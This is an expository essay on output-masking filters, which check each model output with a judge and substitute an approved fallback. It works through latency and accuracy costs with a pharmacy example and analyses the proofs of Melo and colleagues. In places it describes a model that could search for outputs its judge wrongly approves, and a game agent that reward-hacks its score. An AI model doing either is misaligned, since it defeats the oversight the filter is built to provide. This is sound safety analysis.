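# Output-masking filters: replacing a model's disapproved outputs, what this guarantees, and what it costs in running time and accuracy

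## What an output-masking filter is and how its costs are counted

An output-masking filter is a program that checks every output of an AI model before release. It leaves outputs that pass unchanged and replaces those that fail with a substitute that is certain to pass. Computability theory shows that no general procedure can determine, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all of its outputs will meet a given standard. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, present the filter as a way around this limit, because it only has to test each output as it appears. They prove that the filtered system always satisfies the test, provided the model finishes its computation, and they cite the trained filters that block harmful chatbot answers as a practical example. They note only briefly that the system takes longer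 to run and that the substitute may lower its accuracy. Both effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but the calculation needs quantities that people who run filters often don't report.

### The parts and the rule

Take an assistant program in a pharmacy. A doctor's note arrives in shorthand ("1 tab po qd"), and a language model turns it into a direction that a patient can follow: "Take one tablet by mouth once daily." The program whose outputs need checking is the model, M. On an input i, here the doctor's note and the name of the drug, it returns the output M(i). The judge function, J, is a program that takes an input and an output and returns either "approve" or "disapprove". Suppose that this pharmacy's judge approves a direction if it is in plain English and contains exactly one dose and one frequency. The dummy output, d, is the sentence "Ask a pharmacist." The whole filter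 is then three lines long:

```
o = M(i)
if J(i, o) = approve, release o
otherwise, release d
```

The model, the judge and this rule, taken together as one program, make up the masked system.

The guarantee holds only if the judge approves the dummy output too. The judge just described would disapprove of "Ask a pharmacist" because it contains no dose and no frequency, so whoever writes the judge has to add an exception for that sentence. The dummy may also differ from one input to the next, as long as the system always has an approved one available. A pharmacy could instead send the note to a second model, called a fallback model, and release its answer. Nobody knows in advance whether the judge will approve that answer, so the system has to run the judge again and release the fixed sentence if the judge disapproves.

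Amazon's online pharmacy has tested something close to this. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests directions to the technicians who type up prescriptions. If any of five rules fires, MEDIC offers no suggestion and the technician works from the doctor's text. One rule fires when the extracted details conflict with the pharmacy's drug catalog, another when the frequency is missing, and a third when a tablet or capsule has no dose.

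### Satisfying the judge and being acceptable

A filter is sound if the system never releases anything the judge disapproves of, and transparent if the system releases every approved output unchanged. Transparency rules out a pharmacy assistant that answers every note with "Ask a pharmacist", which would be sound but useless. Both terms come from research on monitors that correct programs as they run, where *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the pair as the most widely used definition of enforcement. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) allows a slightly looser transparency, under which a monitor may alter good behaviour if the result is equivalent to the original. The three-line rule meets the strict version of transparency.

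Both properties depend on the judge's verdict, not on whether an output is good. The judge is only a stand-in for a standard that people care about, in this case that the direction is safe and matches what the doctor meant. The verdict can be wrong by that standard in two ways.

A false approval is an approval of an output that is unacceptable by that standard. Pais and colleagues give the example of a prescription for methotrexate capsules to be taken once weekly that was copied out as once daily, an error that could kill the patient. The judge in the example approves the copy because it gives one dose and one frequency in plain English, and the masked system is still sound despite the error.

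A false rejection occurs when the judge disapproves an acceptable output. "Apply to the affected area twice daily" is a normal direction for a cream, but it contains no dose, so the same judge blocks it and the customer has to go and ask. A stricter judge could catch the methotrexate error by comparing the frequency in the direction with the frequency in the doctor's note, but it would probably also make mistakes on notes with unusual abbreviations. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty of using the method in practice, and their proof takes the judge as given.

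### What the check costs in time

Let r be the rejection rate, the share of inputs on which the judge disapproves of the model's output. Every request pays for the model and for the judge. Only the rejected ones pay for a replacement. So:

expected time = model's time + judge's time + r × time to produce the replacement

Suppose the pharmacy's model takes 1 second, the judge takes 0.1 seconds and r is 4%. If the replacement is a fixed sentence, which takes practically no time to produce, every customer waits 1.1 seconds. If the replacement comes from a second model and takes 5 seconds, including the second run of the judge, the average wait rises to 1.3 seconds. Of every hundred customers, 96 still wait 1.1 seconds and 4 wait 6.1. The 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of requests stay within, is therefore still 1.1 seconds, while the 99th is 6.1.

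Research on model cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over the hard cases, uses nearly the same sum. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) calculate the average cost as the first stage's cost plus the second model's cost multiplied by the share of inputs passed on to it. They note that when most inputs are hard, the cascade usually runs both stages and can cost more than the large model alone. Their sum has no separate term for deciding whether to pass an input on, because that decision only compares answers the first stage has already produced. An output-masking filter needs this extra term because its judge function may be a large program in its own right.

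The size of that term depends on how the judge works. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the time that safety checks add to language-model systems that plan a robot's actions, averaged over whole task episodes and excluding the planner and the simulator. A check that only matches strings and states took 0.00 seconds per episode. Checks that make a single call to a small, specially trained model took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. A check in which several models debate each instruction took 9.72 seconds, and one that reasons about every low-level action before the robot performs it took 22.81 seconds. A string-matching judge would use almost none of the pharmacy's time budget, while the slowest kind would overwhelm it.

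Even very fast checks vary in running time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed rule-based checks for systems built from several language models. A check on the contents of memory took 237 microseconds on average when it had to remove a passage, and 402.5 at the 99th percentile. A check on calls to outside tools averaged 109 microseconds when the call went through and 256 when it needed a repair. The test used a mock language model for the repair, so a real one would add its own running time to the second figure. An operator who has promised customers an answer within a fixed time has to add up the slow running times of each part, rather than the averages.

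### What the replacement costs in accuracy

Accuracy here is the share of inputs on which the released output is correct. The model's accuracy is c on inputs where the judge approves its output and a on inputs where the judge disapproves. The replacement's accuracy is b on the inputs where the judge disapproves.

- accuracy without the filter: (1 − r) × c + r × a
- accuracy with the filter: (1 − r) × c + r × b
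- change in accuracy: r × (b − a)

The first term drops out because the filter is transparent, meaning that on approved inputs the customer receives exactly what the model wrote. So the score can change only on rejected inputs.

If the pharmacy receives 1,000 notes and the judge disapproves of the model's direction on 40 of them, r is 4%. If 10 of those 40 directions were correct, a is 25%. "Ask a pharmacist" is never a correct direction, so b is zero and the filter loses those 10 correct answers. Accuracy changes by 4% × (0 − 25%), a loss of 1 percentage point. If a fallback model answers instead and gets 60% of the 40 right, there are 24 correct answers in place of 10, and accuracy rises by 1.4 points.

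If a is zero, none of the blocked directions would have counted as correct, so the filter does not reduce accuracy, even if the dummy is never right.

If the dummy is never right, the loss in accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the judge blocked a correct output. This is close to the share of false rejections, but the two can differ because "correct" and "acceptable" may be different standards. For example, if the model merely copies out "1 tab po qd", a scorer who checks only the dose and frequency will mark it correct, but the pharmacy doesn't want it on the label. Blocking that output lowers accuracy even though it isn't a false rejection.

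Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, split the error of a two-model cascade in the same way, according to which model ends up answering. They derive the best possible rule for handing an input over, which is to do it when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of calling the second model. A judge function instead hands an input over whenever the output fails a test, whether or not the replacement is likely to do better. The paper also shows how a cascade goes wrong when the second model is a specialist that performs well on only some inputs, since a rule that looks only at the first model's confidence will send the specialist inputs on which it does worse. So a fallback model that is accurate overall can still lower the accuracy of a masked system.

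The rejected inputs are also unlikely to be typical. In the MEDIC trial the rules stopped about 20% of suggestions (Amazon rounded the figure for confidentiality), and Pais and colleagues describe the stopped cases as more intricate. They compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions, counting errors that would have led to a "near miss", a mistake that someone catches before it reaches the patient. The other model made 0.58 times as many such errors as MEDIC on the cases that MEDIC answered, and 1.51 times as many over all 1,200 test prescriptions. The comparison seems to count a stopped suggestion as no error for MEDIC. If so, roughly three fifths of the other model's errors were in the fifth of cases that MEDIC declined, and an estimate of that model's value as a fallback based on ordinary prescriptions would have been far too optimistic.

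### Why the rejection rate does not measure the loss

With a dummy that is never right, a rejection rate of 4% is compatible with any loss from zero to 4 points. A filter that rejects 20% of outputs, only 5% of them correct, loses the same single point as the pharmacy's filter does at 4%. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, deal with this by sorting outputs into four groups. Say that the pharmacy's model is right on 900 of the 1,000 notes:

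| | Model's direction correct | Model's direction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 890 | 70 |
| Judge disapproves | 10 | 30 |

The directions that customers receive are now correct 92.7% of the time (890 of 960), up from 90%. But measured over all 1,000 notes, accuracy has fallen to 89%.

A judge that blocked 40 directions at random would have the same rejection rate, but it would block about 36 correct directions and 4 wrong ones, for a loss of 3.6 points. Condessa and colleagues propose a measure, rejection quality, that distinguishes the two judges. It is the ratio of wrong to correct outputs among those rejected, divided by the same ratio among all outputs. The random judge scores 1 and the pharmacy's judge scores 27.

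Whether the filter is worth using depends on how bad a referral to the pharmacist is compared with a wrong direction. Condessa and colleagues give a wrong answer a cost of 1 and a rejection a cost between 0 and 1. On that scale, the unfiltered model's total cost is 100, and the filtered model's is 70 plus 40 times the cost of a referral. The filter therefore lowers the total if a referral has a cost below 0.75. This break-even point always equals the share of blocked directions that were wrong, which here is 30 out of 40.

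Scoring by accuracy alone sets the cost of a referral to 1, the least favourable value for a filter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) criticises benchmarks that give a model the same zero for declining to answer as for answering wrongly. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another factual test, found two models that each got 38.80% of questions right, but one got 30.00% wrong and the other 58.67%. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of a filter, but they show that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many errors they avoid by declining.

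*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead counts an abstention as correct when the question could not properly be answered. Under that convention, "Ask a pharmacist" is the right output for a note that omits the frequency. If 16 of the 40 blocked notes were like that, b would be 40% and the filter would gain 0.6 points, with no change to the model, the judge or the dummy. False rejections still count against a system scored this way. The paper's method reached 96–98% accuracy, but with two of its three models it declined 10% of the questions that had an answer.

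All of these sums treat each output as a separate case, which suits a pharmacy label better than a program that takes many actions in a row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden actions made tool-using language models complete more of their tasks, because a single bad action could silently corrupt records that the rest of the task relied on. The benefit of a rejection then comes several steps later, so calculating r × (b − a) separately for each action would miss it.

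## The proof that a masked model always satisfies its judge

The pharmacy would not need a filter if someone could inspect its model once, before the service opens, and confirm that every direction it will ever write passes the judge. No program can do this for every model, so Melo, Máximo and colleagues use masking instead. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, their 2024 preprint, set out the filter and its proof. The version published in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025 adds longer passages on agents and reasoning models, and the comparison with trained filters. The guarantee is correct and takes a few lines to prove, but it rests on more assumptions than the paper states. The paper's stronger claim, about programs that always finish, is false in general.

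### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes finishes only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish on that input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

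Suppose that a program H could tell, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. Then someone could write a program D that reads the code of another program, uses H to find out whether that program finishes when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H answers "finishes" and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D receives its own code, it does the reverse of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong and cannot exist. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, point out that this result is limited, because people can predict halting for many particular programs, just not for all of them by one method.

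Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program returns for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. Under the theorem, no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. The length of a program's code is easy to measure, but it is not a semantic property.

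Melo and colleagues apply this to a judge that approves at least one output for every input and disapproves of at least one output for some input. "All of this model's outputs satisfy the judge" is then a non-trivial semantic property, so no verifier can decide it for every model. They illustrate this with a model that uses the same trick as program D. The model contains the verifier's code and runs it on itself, then returns a disapproved output if the verdict is "aligned" and an approved one if the verdict is "misaligned".

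### Turning a verifier into a halting test

The paper also sketches a formal proof that anyone with such a verifier could solve the halting problem, but the sketch has a gap. Given a program M and an input i, it constructs a program M′ that first simulates M on i. If M halts, M′ then computes a function that has the property. If M does not halt, M′ is supposed to compute a function that lacks the property, but it never gets past the simulation, so it returns nothing on any input. M′ then computes the nowhere-defined function, and whoever writes M′ cannot choose whether that function has the property.

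The standard proof therefore has two cases, depending on whether the nowhere-defined function has the property. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) notes that running the supposed verifier on a program that never halts shows in advance which case applies. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the full proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint that disputes part of what Melo and colleagues claim. In this proof, after the simulation, M′ imitates a program that differs from the nowhere-defined function in whether it has the property.

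For a judge, we have to choose whether a model that never answers counts as satisfying it. Suppose first that it does, since it never outputs anything the judge disapproves of. For any program A and input x, we can write a pharmacy model that responds to every doctor's note by running A on x, discarding the result and then printing "Take some tablets". The judge disapproves of this direction because it gives no definite dose or frequency. If A runs forever on x, the model never answers, so it satisfies the judge. If A halts, every customer gets a disapproved direction. Anyone who could tell whether the model satisfies the judge could therefore tell whether A halts on x.

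If silence fails instead, change the last line of the model to print "Ask a pharmacist." Now the model passes exactly when A halts on x. The verifier would again solve the halting problem, so it can't exist under either convention. The conclusion that Melo and colleagues draw is right, and only the sketch needs repair. (The repaired version also builds A and x into the model's code. The paper's wording suggests that M′ receives i as its own input, in which case M′ would test M on a different input each time.)

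### Checking every input or only the current one

Rice's theorem is about programs in general, and many AI models are simpler. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and activation functions, so it always finishes. If all its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so in principle someone could run the network on each one and run the judge on every output. Melo and colleagues call the question decidable but intractable in this case.

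The note "1 tab po qd" has 11 characters, or 88 bits at eight bits per character. There are about 3 × 10^26 possible notes of that length. At a billion notes a second, checking them all would take roughly 10 billion years, and each extra character multiplies the time by 256.

Cleverer methods check whole regions of inputs at once. Melo and colleagues suggest one that relies on common networks behaving linearly within each region. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, explains that this does not remove the difficulty, because the number of regions can grow very fast with the size of the network, and verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal also tried a fast method on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The method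 certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output stayed above 0.0002. The full claim may have been false, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, but the bound was too loose to show whether it was.

Masking replaces this inspection with one run of the judge for each output. When a note arrives, the system checks only the direction for that note, not the other 3 × 10^26. The judge must run again for every request, whereas a completed inspection would have required no further checks.

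### The two cases

Write F for the masked system and d(i) for the dummy output on input i. The proof needs three assumptions:

- M finishes on every input and returns an output.
- J finishes on every pair of an input and an output, and always gives the same verdict on the same pair.
- For every input i, the system can produce, in a finite time, an output d(i) that J approves.

The claim is that F finishes on every input i and that J(i, F(i)) = approve.

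For any input i, M finishes and returns some output o, and J finishes and returns a verdict on o. If J approves o, F releases o. If J disapproves of o, F releases d(i), which J approves by assumption. J has no other verdicts, so J approves F's output on every input.

This argument does not depend on how M works. M could be a neural network, a random number generator or a program written by someone who wants the pharmacy to fail. It may give a different answer each time it runs, provided the system stores the output the judge checked and releases that copy.

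Randomness in the judge weakens the guarantee more. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, the same direction may fail on one run and pass on the next, so "J approves this output" no longer has a fixed meaning. The system can guarantee only that each output it took from M passed once. If such a judge passes a certain bad direction 10% of the time, the pharmacy's model writes that direction for 20 customers, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one customer receives it is 88%.

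### Why the filter does not contradict Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a program that reads M's code and always correctly reports whether M satisfies the judge. The filter does not need to determine this, because it builds a different program, F, which satisfies the judge whatever M does. If M writes "Take some tablets" for every note, every customer receives "Ask a pharmacist" and F still satisfies the judge. A single blocked direction proves to the pharmacy that M does not always satisfy the judge, but no number of approved directions can prove that it does while some notes remain untested.

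Someone inspecting F only has to confirm that the code has the right structure and that the assumptions hold for its parts. Melo and colleagues want to extend this approach by starting with a finite set of components proven to have a property and combining them with operations that preserve it. This would give an unlimited number of systems that have the property by construction. They add that the construction works equally well for harmful purposes, since anyone can alter the outputs of a halting program so that it provably violates a judge.

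The model that contains the verifier's code can contradict the verifier because the verifier must give its verdict before the model acts. This doesn't work against a filter, because J judges M's output after M has returned it, when M can no longer change it. M could still contain a copy of J and search for a harmful output that J mistakenly approves, but F would release nothing that J disapproves of.

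The filter also differs in timing from the control strategy in the earlier impossibility argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, on which Melo and colleagues build. That strategy allows a program to run only if another program has first established that the run will not harm humans. The check has to come first because the program acts on the world as it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program that runs a Turing machine T (a simple abstract model of a computer) and then performs a harmful act. This program does harm exactly if T halts, which nobody can always predict.

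A filter doesn't have to predict what M will do if we also assume that M can finish its work without affecting anything outside. The pharmacy's model meets this assumption because it only writes text. A model that sends emails or changes stock records while it works has already acted by the time the judge sees its final answer, so the judge would have to check each action before it happens.

### When the model or the judge does not finish

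If M runs forever on some note, F releases nothing, so the customer gets neither an answer nor a disapproved direction. Soundness therefore doesn't require M to halt, but without a guarantee that it halts, the pharmacy can't be sure of a reply. Melo and colleagues write that alignment becomes undecidable if the model might not halt, because its output may never reach the judge. That is right if an aligned system has to answer, but the masked system meets the weaker requirement of avoiding disapproved outputs whether or not M halts.

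The judge has to finish running as well. Melo and colleagues define it as a program that returns true or false, which implies that it finishes, but they mention only the model when they say where the filter applies. A plausible judge can fail to finish. Suppose a coding assistant's judge should approve only programs that never get stuck in an endless loop. By Turing's proof, no judge can decide this for every program, and one that runs each program to see what happens may itself run forever.

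The usual fix is to change the standard. The judge runs each program on a fixed set of tests for ten seconds and disapproves if any test has not finished. The masked system is sound with respect to this judge, which always returns a verdict, but the judge also rejects good programs that need more than ten seconds.

### Where the approved output comes from

Melo and colleagues require that for every input there is some output the judge approves, but a system also has to be able to find it. One general method is to try every string in order of length until the judge approves one. This search always ends, because an approved string exists and the judge always finishes, but no single time limit is long enough for every judge. Suppose users upload files locked with a 128-bit key, and the judge approves only the right key. Every file has an approved output, but finding it by search could take 3.4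 × 10^38 attempts.

A fixed sentence avoids the search, but the judge must approve it for every input. Suppose the pharmacy's judge also requires a reply in the language of the customer's account. Every customer has an approved output, but no single sentence works for both Spanish and Polish accounts. The pharmacy needs a table with one refusal per language and a rule for languages missing from it.

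On some inputs a refusal is itself unacceptable. Suppose the pharmacy also lets customers type questions, and one writes that she has just swallowed the whole bottle. Any sensible standard would require the reply to tell her to call an ambulance. If the judge enforces this, "Ask a pharmacist" fails on her message and the proof no longer covers it. The pharmacy could add the emergency number to every refusal, so that the same constant reply passes on her message too. It could instead make the judge approve the bare refusal on every input. The proof would then hold, but only because the judge falsely approves a reply that is dangerous to her.

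Some inputs may also have no acceptable output. For example, a judge might require every direction to state a dose and reject any dose that is missing from the note. If a note has no dose, no program could satisfy that judge, with or without a filter. The guarantee is possible only if the rules change, for instance by adding an exception for referrals to the pharmacist.

### Step limits and loops

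A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and finishes when it produces a special end marker. Its design doesn't guarantee that it ever will, so services cut it off after a fixed number of steps. A masked system can do the same with any model M by running it for at most k steps and releasing the dummy output if M has not finished. The system then always stops running M, even if M alone would run forever. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses the underlying fact that a program can always decide whether another program halts within t steps by running it for t steps.

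A time limit discards slow correct answers along with endless runs. Suppose the pharmacy's model exceeds the limit on 2% of notes and would have got 80% of those right. Releasing "Ask a pharmacist" for those notes lowers accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points, on top of any loss from the judge's rejections. A higher limit recovers some of these answers but lengthens the longest wait. No fixed limit recovers all of them for every model, and Turing proved that no program can always determine whether an interrupted run would have finished.

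Replacing unfinished text with a dummy output is safer for the pharmacy than letting the judge decide whether to keep it. If the limit cuts "Take one tablet twice daily for three days" after "daily", the remaining text still has one dose and one frequency, so the judge approves it even though the label no longer tells the patient when to stop.

Melo and colleagues also suggest building the limit into the system's goals. The system's score would be its reward minus a penalty that grows over time and eventually exceeds any possible reward, so that continuing stops being worthwhile. This works only if the model acts to maximise that score, and Melo and colleagues say that nobody can verify in general whether a trained model follows the objective its designers gave it. A counter outside the model stops it whatever its objective is.

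The halting problem returns with agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly, acting on each answer and feeding the result into the next call. Even if every call has a step limit, the agent may never stop. For example, a pharmacy agent might keep checking its inbox for a doctor's reply that never comes. Melo and colleagues point out that the outer loop removes the halting guarantee, and that a judge of single outputs does not automatically cover what the whole agent does. They also mention a technique that deliberately prolongs a reasoning model's thinking by suppressing the end marker and adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop.

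A counter that caps the number of calls in a whole run can guarantee that the agent halts. If an agent may make at most 50 calls, and each call and the action after it together take at most 20 seconds, the agent stops within 1,000 seconds. The counter does not enforce rules about combinations of actions. For example, sending 50 emails to the same doctor may be unacceptable even if each email is acceptable alone, and a judge that checks one email at a time would approve them all.

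### Whether guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable

Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable. This is true for a model with finitely many possible inputs, because a verifier can run the model on each input and run the judge on each output. If there is a time limit per input, the verifier can also calculate beforehand how long the check could take. The claim is false if there is no limit on the length of the inputs.

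For any program T with its input built in, we can write a pharmacy model that runs T for n steps when given a note n characters long. The model prints "Take some tablets." if T has halted by then, and "Ask a pharmacist." otherwise. It always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to the length of the note. If T never halts, the judge approves every output. If T halts after 5 million steps, the model fails on every note of 5 million characters or more and passes on every shorter one. The model therefore always satisfies the judge if and only if T never halts, so a verifier that worked for all models of this kind would solve the halting problem.

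Matos states the same limit for primitive recursive functions, which are those computable by programs that fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. These programs always finish, but no program can decide for every such function whether it ever returns zero. This is the verifier's problem if zero means that the judge disapproves.

Guaranteed halting makes some questions easier. Matos notes that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, and Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, works out which properties are decidable for these and other classes of programs that always halt. One example is behaviour on any finite list of inputs, so a verifier could confirm that a model passes on every note of up to three characters. The other basic kind of decidable property concerns the length of the shortest program that reproduces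 the first n outputs, for each n. Whether a model satisfies a judge on infinitely many inputs is not decidable in general, as the model built around T shows.

A search can also find any violation that exists, by trying notes in order of length until the judge disapproves. If the model may not halt, this search can fail, because it may wait forever for the answer to one note. If never answering counts as a failure, nobody can reliably tell a model that will never answer from one that is about to.

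The proposal's defenders could reply that real computers have finite memory and real models accept inputs of limited length. Agarwal agrees that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to language models with a fixed input limit and finite numerical precision, and applies the NP-hardness result to them instead. But a decidable check can still take far too long to run. The number of full-length inputs to a model that accepts 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 470,000 digits. Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and say that the check should stay within about 2^80 steps, but checking every possible 11-character note would already exceed that limit.

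Gumbau Mezquita challenges the claim differently. He accepts that exhaustive search settles the question for any one finite machine, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no program can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite machines. This matters to anyone who wants a single certificate to cover every form a self-modifying system might take. It does not affect masking, because the two-case proof holds for whichever model is inside the filter at the time. The guarantee holds even if M rewrites itself between notes, as long as M cannot change the step limit, the judge or the replacement rule.

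### Defining the judge

The paper reports no experiment, and Melo and colleagues describe it as a restatement of established theorems in terms of AI. Their simple example of the method keeps a classifier's confidence between 0 and 1, a standard that fits in one line of code.

Most standards are harder to write down. Inner alignment is whether a model follows its intended objective, and outer alignment is whether that objective captures what people want. Masking enforces the judge's standard on every released output, however badly the model's inner alignment has failed. Whoever writes the judge must still solve outer alignment, which Melo and colleagues concede is the hard part. They give the example of a game-playing system that is rewarded for its score and finds a way to collect points without finishing the game. They also cite an argument that no computable function can describe human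 values accurately, because the values may contradict one another.

Better code can't prevent all of a judge's errors. Suppose two doctors send the pharmacy the same note, "1 tab po qd", for the same drug. One means once daily, but the other meant to write once weekly. The model turns both notes into "Take one tablet by mouth once daily", which is right for only one of the patients. A judge that is given only the note and the direction must return the same verdict both times, so it will be wrong about one of them. Giving it the patients' records might help, and Melo and colleagues allow for a judge that takes context into account. The pharmacy would then also depend on those records being correct.

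A judge can also be trained on examples, as in the Constitutional Classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers. Melo and colleagues contrast such learned methods, which lack provable guarantees, with their own. But the two-case proof doesn't depend on how the judge was made. If a trained classifier always finishes and gives fixed verdicts, and the system has a dummy output that the classifier approves, then the system never releases an output the classifier disapproves of. There is no proof that the classifier's verdicts match what people want, but judges written by hand usually lack such a proof too.

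## Numbers and class predictions kept within known limits

Melo and colleagues illustrate masking with a network that takes an image and returns one number, its confidence that the image shows a cat. The training labels are all 0 or 1, but the network has no built-in limits on its output, so it could return 1.3. Reading the number as a probability requires a judge that approves only values from 0 to 1. This judge makes two comparisons, which take almost no time. The masked system's accuracy depends on which approved number replaces 1.3.

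### Three repairs for one number

Melo and colleagues suggest two repairs, a clip function and a sigmoid. The clip function replaces outputs above 1 with 1 and outputs below 0 with 0, and leaves the rest unchanged. The sigmoid replaces every output y with 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A third option is to replace disapproved outputs with a constant dummy value, such as 0.5.

| Network's output | Truth | Clip | Constant dummy | Sigmoid |
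|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

If the image shows a cat, 1.3 is off by 0.3. Clipping removes the error, the sigmoid reduces it to 0.21, and the dummy increases it to 0.5.

The clip and the dummy are transparent because they leave 0.9 and 0.1 unchanged. The sigmoid is not, because it moves every number between 0 and 1 to between 0.5 and 0.73. If the detector's owner counts anything above 0.5 as a cat, an image without a cat that scored 0.1 now counts as a cat. A sigmoid that is in place during training doesn't cause this problem, because the network learns to return perhaps 4 for a clear cat and −4 for a clear non-cat, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98 and 0.02.

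In the last row there is no cat, and the dummy output is closer to the true value than the clipped output is. So clipping is not always the best repair, but it never makes an output worse if the true value is between 0 and 1.

### Why the nearest approved output costs nothing

Clipping moves a number to the nearest approved one. The same repair, which mathematicians call projection, works for several numbers at once if the approved outputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, as it does in a filled square but not in a ring.

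Let y be the network's output, p the nearest approved output and u the truth, which is also an approved output. The claim is that p is no farther from u than y is. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), a paper on the freshness of data, gives a short proof:

1. Go a fraction t of the way from p towards u. The point reached, q = p + t(u − p), is approved because the set is convex.
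2. No approved point is closer to y than p, so |y − q|² is at least |y − p|². Expanding |y − q|² gives |y − p|² − 2t(y − p)·(u − p) + t²|u − p|². Therefore 2(y − p)·(u − p) ≤ t|u − p|² for every t between 0 and 1.
3. Since t can be as small as we like, (y − p)·(u − p) ≤ 0. Geometrically, the lines from p to y and from p to u meet at a right angle or wider.
4. Expanding |y − u|² gives |y − p|² + |p − u|² − 2(y − p)·(u − p). The last term cannot make the sum smaller, so |y − u|² ≥ |y − p|² + |p − u|².

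The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls this the Pythagorean theorem. If accuracy is measured by distance from the truth, replacing a rejected output with the nearest approved one improves accuracy every time. Replacing it with a constant dummy does not guarantee an improvement, as the 0.5 in the first row shows.

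The result can fail if the set of approved outputs is not convex. Suppose a drug comes only in 5 mg and 10 mg tablets, the right dose is 10 mg, and a model predicts 7 mg. The filter replaces this with the nearest approved dose, 5 mg, which raises the error from 3 mg to 5 mg.

The result also applies only to the total distance from the truth, so projection can make individual numbers worse. Suppose a model predicts the flows of water into and out of a full tank, which must be equal. The true flows are 10 and 10, and the model predicts 10 and 8. Projection changes the predictions to 9 and 9. The total distance from the truth falls from 2 to 1.4, but the predicted inflow, which was correct, is now wrong by 1.

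### Keeping classes in a permitted order

A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer that reorders these scores when they break a safety rule. Its main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The original system looks up the scores in a 2 GB table. This is too large for many aircraft, so the system's developers proposed approximating the table with 45 small neural networks.

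Each rule in this method has a condition on the input and a requirement on the order of the scores. The requirement can combine comparisons of the form "class i scores below class j" using "and" and "or". For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must score below at least one of the four turns. Leino and colleagues could express nine of ten published safety rules for ACAS Xu in this form. The tenth limits the value of a score, which reordering the scores cannot enforce.

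The layer works as follows:

1. It collects the requirements whose conditions the input meets. If the scores already satisfy them all, it releases the scores unchanged.
2. Otherwise it splits the requirements into alternatives, each a list of comparisons that must all hold. It first tries those that allow the current top class to stay on top.
3. For each comparison in an alternative, it draws an arrow from the higher class to the lower one. If the arrows form a loop, some class would have to outscore itself, so the layer discards that alternative.
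4. It takes the first alternative without a loop, puts the classes in an order that agrees with the arrows and assigns them the original scores in that order, highest first.

If every alternative contains a loop, no order can satisfy the rules, and the layer returns an error signal in place of a prediction.

In a worked example, the rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score. The layer picks the alternative in which it scores above "weak right":

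| Advisory | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The prediction is still "weak left". Swapping the two lowest scores would have satisfied the rule with less change, so the result is not always the nearest permitted order.

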